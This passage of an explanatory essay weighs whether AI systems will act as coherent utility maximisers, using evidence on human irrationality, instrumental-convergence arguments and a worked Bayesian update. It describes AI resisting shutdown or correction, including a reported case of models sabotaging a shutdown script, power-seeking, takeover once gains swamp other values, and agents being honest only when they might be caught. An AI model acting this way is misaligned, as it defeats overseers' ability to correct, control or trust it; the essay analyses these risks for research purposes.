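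Developers can fix a known fault by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, but rewriting the instructions can make the fault worse. Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B to count how often past returns fell in each range, start from those frequencies and then use its judgement. This greatly increased the sure loss, whereas giving the model the frequencies without the procedure reduced it. Adding a news headline also made the answers less consistent, and details unrelated to the share's return could increase the sure loss tenfold. A developer who tests only short questions with no extra information could therefore miss most of the problem.

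Some inconsistencies please users. A model might advise against an act when a question is worded one way and against refraining from it when the question is worded another way. If raters prefer cautious advice, the developer has no commercial reason to correct this.

Competition between products rewards what customers can measure. Among the 15 models, the more consistent ones tended to forecast better (rank correlation 0.91), so customers who choose the most accurate model will usually get a more consistent one. But accuracy varied little, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 (best) to 0.216 (worst), while the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could tell 101 apart by consistency and only 32 by accuracy. A customer who looks only at accuracy might well pick a model that is much easier to exploit.

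The pressure is stronger where inconsistency directly costs money. An AI that trades against other AIs resembles List's dealers, because it makes similar deals all day and a rival can repeat any trade that exploits it. Competition there should quickly remove circular prices and probabilities that don't add up. It should have little effect on how a model ranks moral wrongs, or on whether its preferences stay the same from one day to the next in an area where it never trades. Even in business the pressure has limits, since companies survive with boards whose votes can produce circular preferences.

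### Systems that help train their successors

An AI that works on the training of its successor comes closest to the self-improving agent Omohundro had in mind. It can write test questions, compare answers from thousands of conversations and change the training. These abilities make Grace's conditions of detecting a flaw and being able to alter preferences much easier to meet. Andrews's proposed penalties suit this work because they need no human labels. Early experiments suggest that such work can succeed on a small scale. In one that Andrews cites, language models trained on their own output became more consistent in their probabilities. In another, researchers fine-tuned models to reduce the mismatch between current and later forecasts.

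This route could remove failures that no user would notice, including contradictions between conversations, but it would leave those the AI doesn't test for. If an AI writes the test questions and has the same sensitivity to wording as its successor, it may word them all in a way that hides the problem. The AI could also pass on its own habits through the training examples it writes.

The aim of consistency also does not determine what the successor will want. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the first makes B the successor's favourite, reversing the second makes it C, and reversing the third makes it A. The three successors would be equally hard to exploit with a money pump, but they would pursue different things.

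## What the evidence does to arguments about AI risk

An AI may pursue a dangerous goal even if its choices are inconsistent. The failures of rational-agent models of people therefore weaken an argument about AI risk only where it assumes that AI will have a kind of consistency that people lack. Some writers would object to using this evidence at all, because they doubt that we can learn much about AI from facts about people.

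### Are people evidence about AI?

Turner and Pope, who proposed shard theory, argued in 2022 that people are the best evidence available about how an intelligent system comes to have values. People are the only general intelligences anyone has been able to study at length. Each person acquires their values by learning over one lifetime, so some process that produces human values must exist, even if nobody can yet describe it in detail. That process leads some people to care about animals that can do nothing for them in return. Supporters of this approach compare it to the study of flight, where the principles that keep a bird in the air also apply to aeroplanes that can lift far more than any bird.

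A common reply, which Yudkowsky has made since the 2000s, is that people are a small and unusual part of the range of possible minds. They share an evolutionary history and nearly the same brain. They also have roughly equal power, so they have to get along. Someone who had always been able to end a conflict by destroying the other side might never have learned to care about anyone. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems. People's restraint may therefore come partly from their surroundings rather than their motives, in which case an AI with the same motives could behave worse.

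An AI that is unlike people is not necessarily dangerous, though. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that if current systems behave well because of a messy mix of strange, non-human drives, a similar mix might make more powerful systems behave well too.

Others think people do fit the model when it matters. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI safety, holds that any artificial system able to reshape the world as people can would be close to a game-theoretic agent, one that acts strategically to get the outcomes it wants. On this view, today's language models are by-products on the way to such systems, and their good behaviour is no more reassuring than that of computer-controlled opponents in a shooting game. A critic who writes under the name faul_sname asked what happens if we drop the word "artificial". The claim should then also apply to people, who don't look much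 like maximisers.

Ruthenis answered that people do act like game-theoretic agents to the extent that they are effective. Those who care only about accumulating resources, with no vices or scruples in the way, tend to gain power steadily, while those who keep switching between passions achieve less. But faul_sname saw no sign that people who care only about resources end up with much more than people who care somewhat and still make time for golf. faul_sname added that refusing to commit murder doesn't stop many people from getting rich, and that they wouldn't get richer by working out how much money would change their minds. Jeremy Gillen, a researcher who joined the exchange, agreed that people have rules like this, but argued that an agent guided only by rules about its immediate acts would be useless, because finding another route when the usual one is blocked requires a goal about the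 future.

Nobody in the exchange produced data, and Ruthenis had not yet done a planned review of the research. The findings on Dutch households give Ruthenis some support, since the more consistent households were wealthier, but the difference was modest. Effective people also show the failures. The money managers in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment made the Allais choices, and loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. A person can pursue a long-term goal such as wealth for decades and still answer a question differently when its wording changes.

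People have general ability even though their choices do not closely fit one utility function. This is strong evidence against the claim that general ability requires such a fit, but much weaker evidence about what a particular way of training AI will produce.

### Pseudo-agents

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pushes toward goals without being a utility maximiser. Since exact maximisation is intractable, every real agent is a pseudo-agent, but some come much closer to maximising than others. A thermostat turns up the heating when a room is cold, and a cleverer one might also open and close the windows. A system much closer to maximising might keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by renovating the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

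A weak pseudo-agent acts less like a maximiser than people do but still makes some result much more likely. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It keeps the house tidy, but it never looks for a new way to tidy, because it has no process for comparing methods.

Grace doubts that businesses will always want something closer to a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage when their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something less ambitious. But they have this reason only when the damage falls on them, so Grace expects the market to supply more agency than is good for everyone else. Long projects also require more than reflexes. A robot that relied on reflexes would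 fail the first time its building's layout changed, and a company that wants an AI to run a factory for a year will pay for one that can adapt.

How much this matters depends on the prediction, because some predictions need far less agency than others.

| Prediction | The least it needs | Human failures that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will seek power as a means | An aim that lasts long enough for extra resources to help | Aims that change with the context, and habits that ignore new opportunities |
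| AI will resist shutdown or correction | An aim that, at that moment, outweighs the reasons to comply | An automatic habit of complying, and slips in carrying out the resistance |
| AI will pursue one goal at any cost | An aim that outweighs all the others in every context and at every scale | Unstable priorities, and several sources of action that pull in different directions |

### Power as a means

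Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often called instrumental convergence. *Goal realisation* is the claim that having things like power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue things like power. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

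The goal realisation claim is hard to deny, but the other claims don't follow from it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To establish the catastrophic goal pursuit claim, someone has to show that AI agents would care so little about humanity that they would disempower it to gain power.

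Thorstad's objection would stand even if the experiments had shown that people maximise expected utility perfectly. An agent that satisfies all four axioms can value fairness, and if it values fairness enough, it will leave the bank alone.

Several researchers have tried to prove something stronger than goal realisation. Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021. In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it chooses. Each of the four states carries a different reward, and the agent cares about where it ends up. If we assign the rewards at random, the largest is in the room three times out of four, so three quarters of the possible reward functions favour staying switched on. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which "most" rearrangements of the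 rewards favour acts that keep more options open.

Thorstad responds by adding a place called Dreamland, where the agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep, but can do them in many different states. If Dreamland has nine states, the largest reward lands there 9 times in 13, or 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the room and 8% for shutdown. Perhaps most agents would go there, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would notice that the nine states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. To predict its behaviour, we need to know how training produces goals, and training does not assign them at random.

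In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) had already replied to an earlier paper by Thorstad with a version of the argument that doesn't need the counting. Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent could bring about. Suppose a new position lets an agent bring about every lottery it could before, and also shift each of them a little in any direction it chooses. The agent can then take its favourite old lottery and move some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes therefore prefers the new position, and will take at least a small risk to reach it. More money or computing power might come close to having this effect.

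Most real choices give an agent some options and take away others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of acts by power can predict all such choices without some information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One act lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any outcome it likes to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might give one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1. It prefers the first act, because ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while making a good outcome more likely gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers the second act, because ruling out a bad outcome gives it only 1/3, while making the good outcome more likely gives it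 1/2.

The difficulty disappears for an agent near absolute power, because it can bring about almost any outcome and so get what it wants, whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for an AI with a good chance of near-total control. It is less predictive for an AI in a world with many powerful agents, where grabbing power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life.

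Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility and are certain that their utilities will never change, so these results might not hold for agents that fail in the ways people do. The clients of the Philippine bank chose to have fewer options, which was not foolish for those who did so because they distrusted their later selves. An AI whose aims shift with the context might also lock away some of its resources. But even a saver who locks up money usually wants more of it. Someone who makes the Allais choices would still like every prize to be larger, and a loss-averse person is more reluctant to give up what they have than the standard model predicts. These failures change how much an agent will give up to gain power, but power remains attractive to it.

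Short-lived aims are a better defence. A model whose aim lasts for only one conversation gains nothing from resources that take longer than that to use, such as a power station. If training on long tasks makes a model's aims coherent only until the task ends, the length of the task limits how much power is worth acquiring. This limit is somewhat reassuring when a task takes an hour, but much less so when it takes several years.

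### Shutdown and correction

An AI needs no lifelong goal to resist shutdown. It is enough that it cares about finishing today's work and notices that it can't finish while switched off. Suppose finishing is worth *V* to it, disobeying its operators costs it *K*, and resistance would succeed with probability *p*. Ignoring everything else, it will resist if

*p* × *V* > *K*.

If *V* is 10 and *K* is 4, the AI resists whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 40%. If *K* rises to 12, it never resists. This holds even if the AI's other preferences are intransitive or *V* changes tomorrow. It also fits the behaviour of the models that sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. They mostly stopped doing so once the instructions gave shutdown priority, which might have raised *K*.

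An AI that shared some human failures of rationality would be harder to correct. If its operators wanted to move it from its present project to one it valued 1.5 times as much, an expected utility maximiser would agree. An agent that weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains would refuse, because losing the present project would count as 2.25 and gaining the new one as only 1.5. An agent that discounts hyperbolically might agree on Monday to shut down on Friday, then change its mind on Friday afternoon when one more reward is close. Framing effects could lead a model to accept "shutdown" but resist "replacement", even when the operators mean the same thing by both.

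Random variation does not protect operators either, at least when there are many copies. If each of 1,000 copies independently accepts shutdown 99% of the time, about ten will refuse. Variation would help the operators later, since a copy that resists may make a mistake in a long plan to stay in operation.

The argument fails if the AI complies out of habit, because it then never makes the comparison. It also fails if the AI has a strong enough aversion to the act of resisting, like faul_sname's refusal to commit murder. Tarsney allows that an AI might have such an aversion to seeking power, but notes that someone who knows nothing about its preferences should consider an attraction to power just as likely. Gillen accepted that some arguments that coherent agents must resist correction don't apply to agents with preferences about how things happen as well as how they turn out. But this holds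 only if developers can control those preferences and the preferences stay the same as the AI learns. An agent as sensitive to context as the models in Sun and colleagues' shopping experiment might lose its aversion when somebody describes the situation differently.

To protect a goal from change, an agent has to care now about what it will want later. People can do this without satisfying the axioms of rational choice. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if their choices between gambles were inconsistent.

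### One goal at any cost

Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments. The system understands the goal but gives no weight to anything its instructions left out.

An AI that is slightly misaligned, such as one that cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea, would not disempower people. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could be bad enough to lead an AI to do so. The AI might give too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it would outweigh that harm.

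Swamping can happen without any change in the AI's values. Suppose an AI values leaving people in control at 1,000 and each unit of its own project at 1. If taking control would add 100 units, it leaves people in control. If it becomes capable enough that taking control would add 2,000 units, it takes over. If the project's value grows only with the square root of the extra units, taking control has to add more than a million of them before the AI does so. If the value levels off at 500, the AI never takes over. All of these agents maximise expected utility. They differ in how the project's value grows, which the axioms don't specify.

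People are mostly like the last of these agents. Thorstad remarks that most of us find the prospect of world domination rather unappealing, even apart from the low chance of success. Human priorities are also unstable, and someone who decides to sacrifice everything for a cause may soon change their mind. The human evidence weakens this prediction more than the other two. An AI that resembled people in having several sources of action, each active in different contexts, would be unlikely to give any one aim priority everywhere.

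Thorstad also argues that modern systems understand too much to make the mistake Russell describes. Experimenters once trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it ended up collecting keys and ignoring the chests. A language model can explain why that is pointless. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

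The refusal is good evidence that GPT-4o understood what people would want. It is weaker evidence about what would control a more capable system over months of work. Stated preferences often fail to predict effort, and the models in Zheng's experiment gave correct probabilities but then did not base their choices on them. Still, the refusal undermines the older version of the worry, in which programmers write down a formal goal and the machine takes it literally.

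Having several motives does not permanently safeguard an agent against becoming a rational maximiser. In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (ricraz) complains that advocates of shard theory are so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglect how one could develop from simpler drives. Ngo's example is a person whose ordinary concern for others' welfare grows into a strict utilitarianism that directs much of what they do. This does happen to some people. It seems to be rare, but AI developers may be selecting for something like it when they reward success on long projects.

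### Inconsistent and still powerful

The strongest reply to Thorstad and Grace does not assume that AI will be coherent. A system with odd and conflicting goals will still take what people have if none of those goals gives much weight to people. An AI might want to turn the world into granite spheres but have every human bias, break the axioms of rational choice when little is at stake, and work on the spheres only a fifth of the time. If it were capable enough, this inefficiency would only slow it down.

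Human history suggests that agents can be powerful and destructive without having consistent goals. Democracies reverse their policies when governments change, and still collect taxes, raise armies and put down rebellions. Companies buy up their competitors even though their boards could vote in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Hunters and loggers in North America wiped out the passenger pigeon, once among the most numerous birds in the world, without any stable goal that required its extinction. Even Grace, who is looking for gaps in the case for AI risk, writes that people already seem enough like utility maximisers "to be alarming".

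Instrumental convergence helps explain how divided agents grow powerful. Many arguments for it compare agents with different goals, but the same reasoning applies to different goals within one agent. One government may want to spend money on schools and the next on tanks, but both want to be able to collect taxes, so both keep the tax office. The parts of a divided AI could likewise all want a data centre, even if they disagree about how to use it.

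The best answer to the historical argument is that people and states hold each other in check, and few of them have a realistic chance at the near-absolute power for which Tarsney's predictions are strongest. In faul_sname's view, agents that will do anything for their goals have trouble finding others to cooperate with, so competition should favour agents with visible scruples. Gillen partly agreed but pointed out that it is also easy and useful to learn to be honest except when one can definitely get away with lying. Which of these an AI learns probably depends on how often it gets caught. An AI much faster than its supervisors, with copies that share its aims, would also face weaker checks than any person or state has.

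### Amodei's view and its critics

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a January 2026 essay that the simple theory of AI risk does not match what researchers see in practice. He described models as psychologically complex, with many humanlike motives and personalities picked up from their training text, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one narrow goal. He thought this complexity could also make them dangerous, for instance if a model took a moral idea to a destructive extreme.

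Critics of Amodei's description objected that instrumental convergence still describes real dynamics, whatever a model's psychology is like. The two positions are mostly compatible. A model with a complex psychology is less likely to pursue one goal above everything else, and much of the evidence on language models supports Amodei on this point, including the weak link between how they rank outcomes and how much effort they make. But a model with twenty motives can learn that access to more computers helps with most of them. Amodei's description would weaken the case for instrumental convergence only if the motives came and went too quickly for resources to be useful, or if some of them reliably opposed taking power.

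Observing how AI agents behave could help settle the remaining questions. If agents on long, unrelated tasks kept acquiring access and resources that their instructions did not call for, that would support the critics, even if no single goal explained all the cases. If agents did this only in tasks that rewarded it, a learned habit would be the simpler explanation.

### A worked update

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the human record should change someone's confidence that AI trained for long projects will fit one stable utility function, restricted enough to predict new choices. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that the first AI with general intelligence will behave as if it maximises a utility function from the claim that AI will do so more and more as it moves well beyond human ability. People are better evidence about the first claim, because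 nobody has observed a person with abilities far beyond the human range.

Take someone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.6. They may be impressed by the pressures towards consistency, or agree with Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, that the coherence argument fails but points to more plausible ones. They then learn about the experiments on people. They judge that a record of failures like this had a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false, on the grounds that whatever makes long-term planners consistent should have worked on people too. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

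(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27.

Now suppose they find out that half of the failures have causes that AI lacks, such as hunger or imprecise nerve cells. Those failures would be just as likely in people whether or not AI fits a utility function, so for that half they raise the first likelihood from 0.2 to 0.8. A rough way to combine the halves is to average them, which gives 0.5. The calculation becomes

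(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.62 ≈ 0.48.

Both calculations use the same experiments and start from the same probability, 0.6. They differ only in how surprising human inconsistency would be if AI were going to be consistent. The experimental record is four times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true in the first calculation, but only 1.6 times as likely in the second. If every human failure had a cause that AI lacked, the record would be equally likely either way, and the probability would stay at 0.6 no matter how many experiments there were.

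If training on human text reproduces some of the failures whose causes AI lacks, and later training doesn't remove them, those failures count against the hypothesis after all. If three quarters of the failures carried over instead of half, the first likelihood would be 0.35 and the result about 0.40. Repeating the update for each new experiment would be a mistake, because the studies mostly concern one species with one kind of brain, and a hundred of them are much closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

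Lowering the probability that an AI fits one stable utility function reduces some risks more than others. Suppose the chance that an AI seriously resists shutdown at some point is 50% if it fits such a function and 40% if it doesn't. Suppose also that the chance that it pursues one goal regardless of the consequences is 30% if it fits and 2% if it doesn't.

| Probability that AI fits one utility function | Chance of serious resistance to shutdown | Chance of pursuing one goal at any cost |
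|---|---|---|
| 0.60, before the human evidence | 46% | 19% |
| 0.27, if AI shares the causes of the failures | 43% | 10% |
| 0.48, if AI lacks half of the causes | 45% | 16% |

With these numbers, even the larger update lowers the chance of resistance to shutdown by only three percentage points, but it roughly halves the chance of pursuing one goal whatever the consequences. Someone who thinks inconsistent agents rarely resist shutdown would replace the 40% with a lower figure and get a larger drop in the chance of resistance.
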